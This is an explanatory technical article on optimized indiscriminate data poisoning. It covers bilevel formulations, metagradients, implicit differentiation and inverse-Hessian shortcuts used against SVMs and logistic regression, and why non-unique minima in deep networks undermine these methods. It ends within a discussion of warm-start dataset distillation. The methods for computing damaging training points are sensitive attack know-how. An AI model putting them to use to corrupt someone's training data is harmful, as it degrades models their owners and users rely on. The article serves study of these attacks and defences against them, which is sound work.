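# Why poison optimization that works on convex models falters on deep neural networks

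## What does it mean to optimize a poison?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker slips corrupted examples into a machine learning model's training set. The model's owner unknowingly trains on them, and the model makes mistakes it otherwise wouldn't. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers poisoned software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed. In one early attack, messages labelled as spam contained long runs of words from legitimate email, so the filter learned to reject legitimate email too.

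NIST sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning, which much of the literature calls indiscriminate poisoning, lowers the model's overall performance. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few inputs the attacker chose in advance. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, which the attacker later adds to any input they want the model to get wrong.

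The crudest indiscriminate attack puts wrong labels on some training examples, and it may need many of them. A more ambitious attacker computes the most damaging examples, using the same calculus that trains the model. This worked well on the simpler models of the 2000s and early 2010s but has worked much less well on deep neural networks, as Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) observed when they reviewed existing attacks in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*.

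### Training as minimization

An image classifier is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Given an image, the formula returns a score for each possible label. For each training example, a loss function returns a number that is smaller the more the scores favour the correct label. The training loss, written L(w), is the average of these numbers over the training set when the weights have the values w. Training means looking for weights that make L(w) small.

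The usual tool is the gradient, a list with one slope per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves all the weights a short way against these slopes, recomputes the slopes at the new position, and repeats, often many thousands of times. A stationary point is a place where every slope is zero, which can be the bottom of a valley, the top of a hill, or the middle of a mountain pass.

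The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describe its curvature. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes. A model with p weights has a Hessian with p² entries, which is manageable for a spam filter with 54 features (about 3,000 entries) but a serious problem for a network with ten million weights (100 trillion entries).

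A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, in that a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface. Every stationary point, where the slope is zero, is therefore a global minimum, though many settings of the weights may tie for the lowest loss. A strongly convex loss curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction, so it has exactly one lowest point. Logistic regression, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of the input features into a probability, has a convex loss. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights makes the loss strongly convex. Deep networks have nonconvex losses with many valleys and passes, and the valley in which training ends can depend on where it began.

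### The attacker's problem

Write D_tr for the clean training data and D_p for the poisoned points. The attacker picks D_p first, and the victim then trains on everything. Lu and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game, an economist's model in which a leader commits to a move and a follower makes the best reply to it. The leader has to choose with the reply in mind:

choose D_p to maximize J(w*), where w* minimizes L(w) on D_tr and D_p together.

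J is the average loss on a validation set, a collection of clean examples that the attacker keeps out of training. Maximizing J is a bilevel problem because J depends on the solution of another optimization problem. The victim's training is the inner problem, and the attacker's choice of data is the outer problem.

J is a proxy for the attacker's goal, which is to lower accuracy on the test set. The attacker does not have the test set, so J uses the validation set instead. J also measures loss rather than accuracy, because loss changes smoothly. Accuracy changes only when an image flips from right to wrong, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction to follow. Both substitutions can make the attack look more effective than it is. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, point out that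 the validation error is a biased estimate of the true error, since the attacker has tuned the poison against it. They therefore measure the effect on separate test data. The usual measure on test data is the accuracy drop, which is test accuracy after clean training minus test accuracy after training on the poisoned data, in percentage points.

The attacker needs poison points that the model learns from and that lead it to weights that perform badly on everything else. Merging the two levels, so that the attacker maximizes the same training loss that the victim minimizes, makes the problem much easier to solve, but the solution usually doesn't achieve this goal. Lu and colleagues explain that an attacker can raise the combined loss by inserting points that no model could fit. The victim's model then does badly on the poison but as well as ever on clean images.

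The difficulty of the problem depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. In the version that matters for deep networks, the attacker controls a few percent of the data. Lu and colleagues add poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean training set, or about 2.9% of the final training data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, instead replace 1,000 of 40,000 training images (2.5%) from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their poisoned images must have legal pixel values. This restricts the attacker, because a point placed far from all real data can influence training more than any actual picture could. Lu and colleagues alter only the images, while Engstrom and colleagues let the optimizer change the labels too.

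In both papers the attacker knows the clean training data and the victim's training procedure, but not the test set. Few real attackers know this much. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defends such assumptions as a worst-case benchmark. It is sensible to read the results this way, because if an attack fails with all this information, an attacker with less is unlikely to do better by the same method.

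The victim then trains from scratch, with fresh random weights, and the attacker can influence the model only through the data. Fine-tuning, where the victim slightly adjusts a published model, is easier to attack because the attacker may be able to download the same starting weights.

### Two neighbouring problems

Small changes to the formulation produce problems that look almost the same but behave very differently. Results for one problem are often applied to another without a warning.

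Targeted poisoning changes the outer problem. In the version that *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) writes out, the victim trains exactly as before, but the attacker wants the trained model to give one test image a particular wrong label. A network is flexible enough to mislabel a single image and stay correct on the rest. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) reported targeted misclassification in modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet, a photograph collection with more than a million training images, after perturbing only a small fraction of the data. We can infer very little from that result about whether perturbing the same fraction could lower accuracy on ImageNet as a whole.

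Engstrom and colleagues call the indiscriminate goal "strictly more challenging" than targeted and backdoor attacks. That is a bit too strong logically, since a model with ruined accuracy might still correctly classify the one image a targeted attack chose, but it holds up in practice. Lu and colleagues used MetaPoison, a targeted method from 2020, to lower overall accuracy on CIFAR-10. It did less than half the damage of the attack they had designed for that purpose, which they attributed to MetaPoison's original objective.

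The other change is to the inner problem. If the attacker can slightly perturb every training image, the victim has no clean data. Researchers call the perturbed images unlearnable examples, and the "attacker" is often a data owner who wants to publish pictures without letting others train on them. Goldblum and colleagues describe work by Fowl and others that altered every image in a dataset and left models trained on it unable to classify accurately. An attacker with a budget of 2.5% has a much harder task, because for every poisoned image the victim also sees 39 clean ones that pull the weights back towards the right answer. Lu and colleagues note that even the merged, single-loss version of the problem becomes workable when the model has no clean images left to do well on.

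Surveys do not always distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues list a gradient-alignment method by Fowl and others among untargeted attacks, alongside methods that inject corrupted samples, but do not say what share of the data it alters. A reader could easily conclude that subtle changes to some of the images are enough to wreck a deep network. Showing this for indiscriminate poisoning with a small budget requires separate evidence.

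### From search to gradient

The obvious way to find good poisoned points is to make candidate sets, train a model on each, measure J, and keep the best set. But every trial requires a full training run, and the space of candidates is enormous. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so choosing 1,000 poisoned images means choosing 3,072,000 numbers, not counting the labels.

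If a training run takes one minute, slightly changing each of those numbers in turn to see whether J rises or falls would take close to six years and yield a single gradient. Randomly changing all the numbers at once doesn't solve the problem, because a random direction in a space with d dimensions is almost perpendicular to the direction of steepest ascent. The slope along it is typically only about 1/√d of the maximum, or roughly 1/1,750 here. Muñoz-González and colleagues dismissed this sort of blind search as too computationally demanding even for the far smaller problems of 2017.

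In principle, the attacker can compute all 3,072,000 slopes together. For an ordinary function with many inputs and one output, software can compute the whole gradient in a small multiple of the time it takes to evaluate the function once. The attacker could then improve the poison in rounds: train on the current version, compute how J changes with each pixel, move each pixel a little in the harmful direction, clip it to a legal value, and train again. Engstrom and colleagues work this way, training a new model from a new random start in every round.

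Such an attacker needs the metagradient, also called the hypergradient or outer gradient. It is the gradient of J with respect to the poisoned data, where J is measured after training. The gradient used in training is taken with respect to the weights, with the data held fixed. The metagradient instead accounts for how changes in the data change the weights that training produces.

J contains no direct mention of D_p. It is a loss on clean validation images, and the poison affects it only by changing the weights. If the attacker holds the weights still and asks how J varies with the poisoned pixels, the answer is exactly zero, and Lu and colleagues warn that the simplest gradient methods fail for this reason. The chain rule puts the missing link back:

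dJ/dD_p = (dJ/dw*) (dw*/dD_p).

The first factor is the sensitivity of the validation loss to the trained weights. It is easy to get because it takes the same computation as an ordinary training step, applied to validation images. The second factor is the sensitivity of the trained weights to the poisoned data, which both Muñoz-González and colleagues and Lu and colleagues identify as the hard part.

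A toy case illustrates the second factor. Let the model be a single number w, the training data be n numbers, and the loss on each be its squared distance from w. The value w* that minimizes the average loss is the mean of the data. If the attacker adds one poisoned number z, the new mean is the old total plus z, divided by n + 1. So dw*/dz = 1/(n + 1), and with 99 clean numbers, raising z by 1 moves the trained model by 0.01. The first factor is 2(w* − v), where v is the mean of the validation numbers. The attacker can multiply the two factors to find which way to move z and how much each step will gain, without retraining the model.

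All of this was easy because the solution of the inner problem had a formula. A deep network's solution has none, so the only known way to find its final weights is to train it. The sensitivity, dw*/dD_p, is also no longer one number. With ten million weights and 3,072,000 poisoned values, it is a table of about 31 trillion entries. The metagradient has only 3,072,000 entries, and a suitable method can compute the product of the two factors directly, without writing out the table. But the method still has to account for how a slight change to one pixel in one training image shifts the outcome of the whole training run.

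Engstrom and colleagues divide attempts to do this into two families. Implicit differentiation uses the fact that the training gradient is zero at a minimum. When the data change slightly, the weights must shift to make the gradient zero again, and that requirement determines the shift. Unrolling treats the training run as one long calculation and differentiates through its steps.

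## Why did the method work on convex models?

The earlier gradient-based poisoning attacks that Muñoz-González and colleagues reviewed in 2017 all used implicit differentiation and targeted models with a convex training loss. Most such models, including logistic regression, have no formula for the trained weights, so you have to run the training to find them. However, there is a formula for how sensitive those weights are to a poisoned point.

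### Deriving the sensitivity

Suppose the attacker adds one poisoned point with features x and a fixed label. Let L(w, x) be the loss on all the training data, including the poison, and let g(w, x) be its gradient with respect to the weights. If training ends at the minimum w*, then

g(w*, x) = 0.

If the attacker changes x and the victim retrains, the minimum moves, but the gradient at the new minimum is also zero. The equation therefore holds for every x, with w* now a function of x. A quantity that is always zero has a rate of change of zero, and the chain rule splits this rate into two parts. Changing x alters the gradient directly, at the rate ∂g/∂x. It also moves the weights, and the Hessian H gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. The two effects must cancel:

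∂g/∂x + H (dw*/dx) = 0.

Multiplying by the inverse of H gives

dw*/dx = −H⁻¹ (∂g/∂x).

Everything on the right describes the end of training. The attacker needs the final weights and the data, but not the starting weights, the step sizes or the order in which the victim went through the examples. Since only the poisoned point's own loss depends on x, ∂g/∂x involves a single training example. The metagradient follows from the chain rule:

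dJ/dx = −(dJ/dw*) H⁻¹ (∂g/∂x).

The formula resembles the law of a spring, whose displacement is the force divided by the stiffness. ∂g/∂x is the force that a change in the poison exerts on the weights, and H is the stiffness. The same force moves the weights much farther in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves steeply.

A model with a single weight shows the formula at work. Let the model predict y as wx, and let the training loss be half the sum of (wx − y)² over the data, plus a penalty of half w². This is ridge regression. The clean points (x, y) are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the attacker adds a poisoned point (x, −1). The gradient is

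g = (6 + x²)w − (5 − x).

With the poison at x = 1, the gradient is 7w − 4, so training ends at w = 4/7, or about 0.571. The Hessian is 7, the coefficient of w. The direct effect of the poison on the gradient is ∂g/∂x = 2xw + 1 = 15/7. The formula gives dw/dx = −15/49, or about −0.306.

If the attacker moves the poison to x = 1.1, the predicted change in w is −0.0306. Retraining gives w = 3.9/7.21, a change of −0.0305. The prediction is less accurate for larger moves. Moving the poison to x = 2 lowers w by 0.271, while the formula predicts 0.306. An attacker therefore takes short steps and retrains after each one.

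### What strong convexity guarantees

The derivation relied on four conditions:

- Training ends precisely at a stationary point, because the whole argument starts from g = 0.
- The Hessian has an inverse.
- The gradient g changes smoothly as w and x change.
- The victim's training ends at the same solution that the attacker used in the calculation.

*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) bases its general method on the implicit function theorem. By this theorem, in the simplest case, where the weights can take any value, a small change in x moves the stationary point along a single smooth path if g is smooth and H is invertible. This result is local, so it doesn't rule out other stationary points where a fresh training run might end.

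A strongly convex loss has only one stationary point, and its Hessian is invertible. A matrix has no inverse when it sends some nonzero vector to zero, which for a Hessian means that the loss has no curvature in that direction. Strong convexity prevents this because it guarantees curvature of at least some positive amount μ in every direction.

In practice the curvature often comes from the penalty on the size of the weights. A penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² adds λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian, and since a convex loss never curves downward, the total curvature is at least λ everywhere. Mei and Zhu rely on this for logistic regression. The penalty matters most when a model has more features than training examples. Some combinations of weights then have no effect on any prediction, so without the penalty the loss would be flat along them.

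*Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo, 2023) explains the same advantage in terms of the training process. If the loss is strongly convex and its gradient doesn't change too abruptly, gradient descent with a small enough step is a contraction: each step brings any two sets of weights closer together by at least a fixed factor. In the ridge example with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance between them by 0.3. Two training runs that start at w = −10 and w = 10 are about 0.0001 apart after ten steps. The starting point has almost no effect on the result, so the attacker doesn't need to know it.

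Strong convexity also helps the attacker compute the metagradient accurately. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that the metagradient can be inaccurate if training stops too early, because g is not quite zero. On a strongly convex loss, the distance to the minimum is at most the size of the remaining gradient divided by μ. The attacker can measure that gradient and keep training until the bound is small enough.

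The attacker's own problem is still not convex. Suppose the validation set in the ridge example is the single point (1, 1), and J is half the squared error on it. Starting from x = 1, gradient ascent moves the poison right until it reaches x ≈ 10.6, where J is about 0.55. Starting from x = −1, it moves the poison left forever, and J rises towards 0.5 without reaching it. Both attacks use exact gradients, but the second never reaches the better poison at x ≈ 10.6.

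### Coping with the kink in a support vector machine

The remaining condition, smoothness, fails for the support vector machine (SVM), one of the most popular convex models. An SVM separates two classes with a boundary chosen to leave a wide margin on either side. Its hinge loss is zero for a point on the correct side and outside the margin, and rises linearly as the point moves into the margin and across the boundary. The loss has a kink where the rise begins, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else. The training data therefore contribute nothing to the Hessian, even though the points at the kink hold the boundary in place.

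Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, avoided this problem by sorting the training points into three sets. Margin support vectors lie on the edge of the margin. Error support vectors lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. Reserve points lie outside the margin, on the correct side of the boundary, and have no effect on the solution.

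When the poison moves slightly, each margin support vector must stay on the edge, which gives one equation per vector. These equations are part of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the zero-gradient rule to problems with constraints. Differentiating them gives a linear system much like the one above, with a matrix of similarities between the margin support vectors in place of the Hessian.

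This works only while no point moves from one set to another. When a point does, the path of the solution has a corner, and the old slope no longer applies. Biggio and colleagues had no easy way to compute how far the poison could move before this happened, so they took many tiny steps of fixed length and updated the SVM after each one. A later account of the attack, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), also uses a fixed step. If the poison becomes a reserve point, it stops affecting the model and the attack stalls. The attacker can reduce this risk by starting from a mislabelled example well away from the boundary.

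Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they present in detail, a single poisoned image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. It did much more damage than the randomly chosen mislabelled image from which the attack started. However, one point among 101 can strongly influence the model, and the results varied widely when they repeated the experiment on other random samples.

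The method also works on SVMs with curved boundaries. These use a kernel, a function that measures the similarity between two points, and their training problem is still convex. The attack depends on the shape of the loss as a function of the quantities that training adjusts, so a convex model can have a curved boundary.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, dealt with the kink by smoothing it. They replaced the hinge loss in the attacker's calculation with

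δ log(1 + exp((1 − m)/δ)),

where m is the model's score multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1). The smaller δ is, the more closely this curve follows the hinge. Without smoothing, the Hessian contains only the λ from the penalty, and Koh and colleagues report that the resulting gradient is a very poor guide to where the poison should move.

### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

For a model with p weights, storing the Hessian takes memory proportional to p², and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. Koh and colleagues attacked a classifier that uses 89,527 word counts to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Its Hessian has about 8 billion entries, which fill 32 gigabytes at four bytes each, and p³ is about 700 trillion. The attacker would have to repeat this work after every move of the poison.

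Fortunately for the attacker, the metagradient requires only the product of the inverse with one vector. Let v be the solution of

H v = dJ/dw*.

Then dJ/dx = −v · (∂g/∂x). The attacker solves one linear system and uses the same v for every feature of every poisoned point, whereas computing dw*/dx in full would mean solving a separate system for each feature of the poison.

Muñoz-González and colleagues recommend using conjugate gradients to find v without inverting H. The method starts from a guess and improves it step by step, choosing each new direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. In exact arithmetic it finishes within p steps, and it often gets close much sooner, especially if the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss are not too far apart. The standard version requires positive curvature in every direction, which strong convexity provides.

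Each step of conjugate gradients uses H only to multiply some vector z. Since H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, the attacker can estimate this product by moving the weights slightly along z and recomputing the gradient:

H z ≈ [g(w + hz, x) − g(w, x)] / h, for a small number h.

In the ridge example, the gradient is 7w − 4. Moving w by 0.01 changes the gradient by 0.07, and dividing that change by 0.01 gives the Hessian, 7. With millions of weights, the same trick gives the product of the Hessian and a vector from two gradient computations, without storing the matrix. Automatic differentiation can also compute this product exactly. Memory use then grows in proportion to p instead of p², and the running time is the number of conjugate gradient steps multiplied by the time to compute one or two gradients.

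This avoids the heaviest computation, but the attacker still has to train the model accurately and solve a new linear system after every change to the poison.

### Steering and damaging linear models

Mei and Zhu extended the approach from the SVM to any learner with a convex loss and well-behaved constraints, as long as the attacker changes continuous quantities such as features. Their attacker tries to move the trained weights close to a chosen target while changing the data as little as possible. One experiment altered a dataset of 1,600 wines so that an SVM would rely almost entirely on alcohol content to predict quality. Another altered the Spambase dataset of 4,601 emails so that a logistic regression spam filter would ignore the word "credit". Both attacks reached their target weights with smaller total changes than simpler methods needed, by the paper's own measure of effort: 370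 versus 515 for the wines and 232 versus 390 for the emails.

For ordinary linear regression, the attack even had an exact solution. Mei and Zhu used records of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year between 1900 and 2000. The number fell by about 0.1 per year, which indicates warming. The best attack erased this trend by altering the whole record slightly when the attacker minimized the sum of the squared changes, or by changing a single year by a large amount when the attacker minimized the sum of their absolute sizes.

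These experiments show that an attacker can steer a convex model precisely. They are weaker evidence about indiscriminate poisoning with a small budget, because Mei and Zhu let the attacker alter the entire training set and did not report test errors.

Muñoz-González and colleagues measured how poisoning affected test error. On Spambase, they trained two linear classifiers on 100 clean emails: logistic regression and ADALINE, which minimizes squared error. When poison made up about 15% of the training data, the classifiers' error rose to as much as 30%. On MNIST, they trained a logistic regression on 1,000 clean images of all ten digits. Adding up to 60 poisoned images, less than 6% of the training set, almost doubled its error, while random mislabelling did much less damage. In a smaller test with three digits, 10 poisoned images raised the error from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% for random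 mislabelling.

Muñoz-González and colleagues computed these poisons by unrolling training runs of 60 to 100 steps rather than by using the implicit formula. On a strongly convex loss, the two methods give nearly the same gradient once the run is long enough. The results are therefore good evidence that gradient ascent can poison convex models, but they don't test the implicit formula.

Koh and colleagues used the formula on larger datasets and against a victim who tries to defend the model by discarding the most anomalous-looking 5% of each class before training an SVM. The attacker adds poison equal to 3% of the clean data. Koh and colleagues call their version of the gradient method the influence attack because statisticians use the same formula in influence functions to estimate how a training point affects a model.

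A theorem about two-class SVMs and logistic regression made the search much smaller. Under mild conditions on where the poisons may lie, an attacker who can produce certain weights with a set of poisons can produce the same weights with copies of two distinct points, one from each class. The Enron spam dataset has 4,137 training emails, each represented by 5,116 word counts. Without the theorem, the attacker would have to optimize about 124 poisoned emails, or some 630,000 numbers. With two points, there are about 10,000.

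Koh and colleagues compared the influence attack with two attacks that avoid the metagradient. In one, the KKT attack, the attacker first chooses "decoy" weights that have a high test error but still fit the clean training data fairly well, then searches for poisons that make the training gradient zero at those weights. On a strictly convex loss, a zero gradient guarantees that training ends there, so the attacker never needs the Hessian.

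The min-max attack solves the merged, single-loss version of the problem. It usually produces poisons that the model fails to fit, so Koh and colleagues allowed only poisons with a low loss at the decoy weights.

Without any poison, the SVM's test error was 2.9% on Enron and 11.9% on IMDB. For each attack, the table gives the error under whichever defence worked best.

| Attack | Test error on Enron | Test error on IMDB | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
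|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The influence attack did a little better, causing an error of at least 21% on Enron, when the attacker also tracked how the poison changed the victim's filters. But it was still by far the slowest of the three, even though it used a graphics processor and the KKT attack did not. Koh and colleagues attribute the slowness partly to the inverse Hessian, and note that gradient ascent can get stuck at poor local solutions. So the metagradient worked on convex models, but it was not the best way to attack them. All three results may be somewhat inflated, because the attacker knew the test set and optimized the poison against it.

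The influence attack had almost no effect on an SVM that distinguished the digits 1 and 7, a task on which Biggio and colleagues had succeeded with a single poison. This SVM had 13,007 training images instead of 100, and anomalies were filtered out. Steinhardt and others had already shown that no attack with so little poison could do much harm on this dataset when two of these filters were in place. The attack failed here because no poison could do enough damage, so a better gradient would not have helped.

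The attacks that worked often remained effective when the victim trained differently from how the attacker had assumed. Koh and colleagues computed poisons for an SVM trained to its exact minimum, then had the victim make a single pass through the data with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one or a few examples at a time. In another test, the victim used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. The poisons remained effective in both cases, except when the victim discarded the points that the model fitted worst. The influence attack was more sensitive to the strength of the penalty, λ. When the victim used a tenth of the λ that the attacker had assumed, the error on Enron fell below 10% against a filter that removes points far from the centre of their class. Muñoz-González and colleagues likewise found that poisons computed for ADALINE did about as much damage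 to logistic regression, and vice versa.

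## What goes wrong when training has no single solution?

The sensitivity formula for convex models works because training has only one solution, but a deep network usually has a vast number of them. Suppose a network with ten million weights fits 40,000 CIFAR-10 images perfectly, giving each image a prescribed score for each of the ten classes. The fit imposes 400,000 equations on ten million unknowns, which typically leaves about 9.6 million independent directions in which the weights can move without changing any training prediction. Researchers call such a model overparameterized.

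These solutions all have the same training loss, but they can give different predictions for images outside the training set, and the attacker measures J on those images. The symbol w* now stands for a set of solutions, so J(w*) is undefined until someone specifies which solution to use. *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) calls a bilevel problem in this state "not well-posed".

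### Choosing among equal minima

When the follower has several optimal solutions, bilevel theory has two standard rules for which one it picks. Under the optimistic rule, it picks the one that is best for the leader, and under the pessimistic rule, the one that is worst. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) explains that the right rule depends on whether the follower is cooperative or adversarial. For a poisoner, the optimistic rule means that the victim ends up with the most damaged of all the models that fit the data, and the pessimistic rule means the least damaged.

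Neither describes someone training a network, because the victim has never seen J and isn't trying to raise or lower it. Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, make the same objection about tuning a model's settings, where the training process should have no access to the validation data. They instead propose a selection map, a function that takes the data and the starting weights and returns the stationary point where training ends. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems*, likewise model the follower as a fixed algorithm with a given initialization and step size. They argue that expecting any follower to find the global minimum of a general nonconvex loss is unrealistic.

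For deep learning, a suitable rule defines w* as the weights that a given optimizer reaches from a given initialization. If the victim trains on random batches, the rule must also specify the order of the data. J then has a definite value for each seed, but that value varies between seeds.

### Two starting points that call for opposite moves

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Its prediction for an input with two features is w1 times the first feature plus w2 times the second. The training set is a single input (1, x) with label 2, and the attacker controls x. The loss is

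½(w1 + x·w2 − 2)²,

which is zero everywhere on the line w1 + x·w2 = 2. The attacker wants to raise the prediction at the input (1, 0), which is simply w1.

At x = 1 the line contains (1, 1), (2.5, −0.5) and (100, −98). The optimistic value of w1 is infinite and the pessimistic value is minus infinity, so neither rule helps the attacker choose between nearby values of x. Restricting both weights to between −3 and 3 helps a little, but w1 can still be anything from −1 to 3.

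With a small enough step, gradient descent ends at the point on the line closest to where the weights started, because the gradient is always a multiple of (1, x) and the weights can only move along that direction. Training gives w1 = 2/(1 + x²) from a start of (0, 0) and w1 = 3 − 1/(1 + x²) from a start of (3, 0).

At x = 1, the slopes of these two functions are −1 and +0.5. The attacker should lower x if the victim starts at (0, 0) and raise it if the victim starts at (3, 0). Moving x to 1.1 changes w1 from 1 to 0.905 for the first victim and from 2.5 to 2.548 for the second. Both victims use the same data and optimizer, and both reach zero training loss.

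How much this matters depends on how widely the seeds vary. The slope at x = 1 is half the starting value of w1, minus 1, so it changes sign only when w1 starts above 2. If victims draw their starting weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this happens for about 2.3% of seeds, and the average slope is −1. An attacker who averages over seeds would lower x, which is the right choice for nearly all of them. Non-uniqueness alone therefore doesn't rule out gradient-based poisoning, but it turns the attacker's goal into an average over seeds, each of which needs its own training run. The toy example also doesn't show how much gradients differ between seeds in a real network.

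### Cold start and warm start

After changing the poison, an attacker can retrain the surrogate model from its original starting weights (a cold start) or continue training from its current weights (a warm start). If the attacker trains to convergence, both methods reach the same weights on a strongly convex loss, but they reach different weights in the two-weight example.

At x = 1 the Hessian has a 1 in all four entries. The loss has curvature 2 in the direction (1, 1) and no curvature in the direction (1, −1), so the Hessian is singular, meaning that it has no inverse. The condition that the gradient stays at zero still holds:

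H (dw/dx) = −∂g/∂x.

But at the weights (1, 1), this equation requires only that the rates of change of w1 and w2 add up to −1. The pairs (−1, 0), (−0.5, −0.5) and (4, −5) all satisfy it. The usual remedy is to replace H⁻¹ with the pseudo-inverse, which selects the shortest solution, here (−0.5, −0.5). The formula therefore gives dw1/dx = −0.5. Retraining from (0, 0) gives rates of change of (−1, 0), so the effect on w1 is twice what the formula predicts.

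The −0.5 is the correct warm-start response. If x moves to 1.1 and training continues from (1, 1), w1 falls to 0.955, but retraining from (0, 0) gives 0.905. Arbel and Mairal prove a general version of this for a class of losses with flat sets of minima. The pseudo-inverse gives the exact response to a change in the data when training starts at a minimum. From any other starting point, the response can also include movement along the flat directions, which the equation above does not determine.

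The attacker can't recover this extra movement from the trained model. A victim who starts at (0, −3) ends at (2.5, −0.5), the same point as the victim who started at (3, 0). The cold-start slope is −1 for the start at (0, −3) and +0.5 for the start at (3, 0), but the pseudo-inverse gives +0.25 for both. So an attacker could know the data, the final weights and the Hessian perfectly and still not know which way to move x.

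The gap appears here because the attacker changes a feature, which rotates the line of solutions. If the attacker changed the label instead, the line would shift without rotating, and the derivative of w1 with respect to the label would be 0.5 from every starting point, warm or cold. This independence from the starting point is specific to models that are linear in their weights. A network's internal features change during training, so even a changed label can have effects that depend on the seed.

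### What damping computes

Software for influence functions often avoids the singular Hessian by damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix so that H becomes H + λI. Every flat direction then has curvature λ, and the inverse exists as long as every curvature of H is above −λ.

In the example, starting from (0, 0), the damped formula gives dw1/dx = −1/(2 + λ), which is −0.25 for λ = 2, −0.476 for λ = 0.1, and approaches −0.5 as λ shrinks. No positive λ gives −1. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain why in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*. The damped formula estimates how the model would change under a warm start, where training continues from the current weights w_now on the new data, with an added penalty of (λ/2)‖w − w_now‖² for moving away from w_now.

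Some attackers apply damping without meaning to, because many solvers approximate the inverse Hessian with a truncated series of matrix products. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) points out that stopping after K terms with step size α has roughly the same effect as damping with λ = 1/(αK). Both make the calculation mostly ignore directions in which the loss is nearly flat.

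Damping and weight decay, the penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², both add λI to the Hessian, but weight decay changes where the victim's training ends, while damping changes only the attacker's calculation. With weight decay of λ = 0.1, the two-weight example has a unique minimum, where dw1/dx is −0.907 regardless of the starting point. Damping with the same λ gives −0.476.

A small weight decay penalty isn't enough to make the convex theory apply to real networks. It acts slowly along flat directions. With λ = 0.0005 and a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent closes 0.005% of the remaining distance to the minimum, so halving that distance takes about 14,000 steps. A small penalty also can't make a nonconvex loss convex, because λ would have to exceed the strongest downward curvature anywhere on the surface.

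Real training also stops early. Modern networks typically end at weights that are neither optimal nor stationary, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes, and their Hessians can have negative as well as zero curvature. Researchers commonly replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but drops the curvature of the outputs with respect to the weights. For standard losses, this matrix never has negative curvature, so any amount of damping makes it invertible. Bae and colleagues show that the resulting formula approximates a different training problem that begins at the current weights and penalizes changes to both the weights and the predictions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation for language models.

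Bae and colleagues suggest that an answer to this altered problem is still good enough for many uses, including data poisoning. That is plausible when the victim fine-tunes a model whose weights the attacker has. It is much less plausible when the victim trains from scratch, because the attacker then needs the cold-start response. They find that the difference between the warm-start and cold-start responses is one of the main reasons influence functions are inaccurate for neural networks.

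### How warm-started weights store old data

Warm starts are tempting because the attacker can take a few training steps after each change to the poison instead of repeating the whole run. Vicol and colleagues tested how this affects the result.

Their main task was dataset distillation, which has nearly the same structure as poisoning but the opposite aim. The outer problem is to design a tiny synthetic training set, and the inner problem is to train a model on it. The goal is for the model to do well on a large original dataset that it never trains on directly.

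In one experiment, the original data formed two concentric rings, one per class, and the synthetic set had a single point per class. Two points can't describe a circular boundary, yet with warm starts, the small network trained on them separated the rings almost as well as one trained on all the original data. The two points had traced out the boundary as they moved during the optimization, and the network had fitted their whole path. When Vicol and colleagues trained a new network on the final two points, it separated the rings poorly. None of the pairs from earlier in the run worked either.

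The same thing happened with images. The table shows accuracy on the original data after optimizing one or ten synthetic examples. All three datasets have ten classes, so guessing gives about 10%.

| Training of the inner model | MNIST, 1 / 10 examples | Fashion-MNIST, 1 / 10 examples | CIFAR-10, 1 / 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7% / 89.1% | 33.2% / 83.0% | 17.6% / 46.9% |
| Warm start | 90.8% / 97.5% | 88.2% / 94.2% | 50.3% / 59.8% |
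| New model trained on the warm-start examples | 12.9% / 17.1% | 7.0% / 12.6% | 10.2% / 8.9% |

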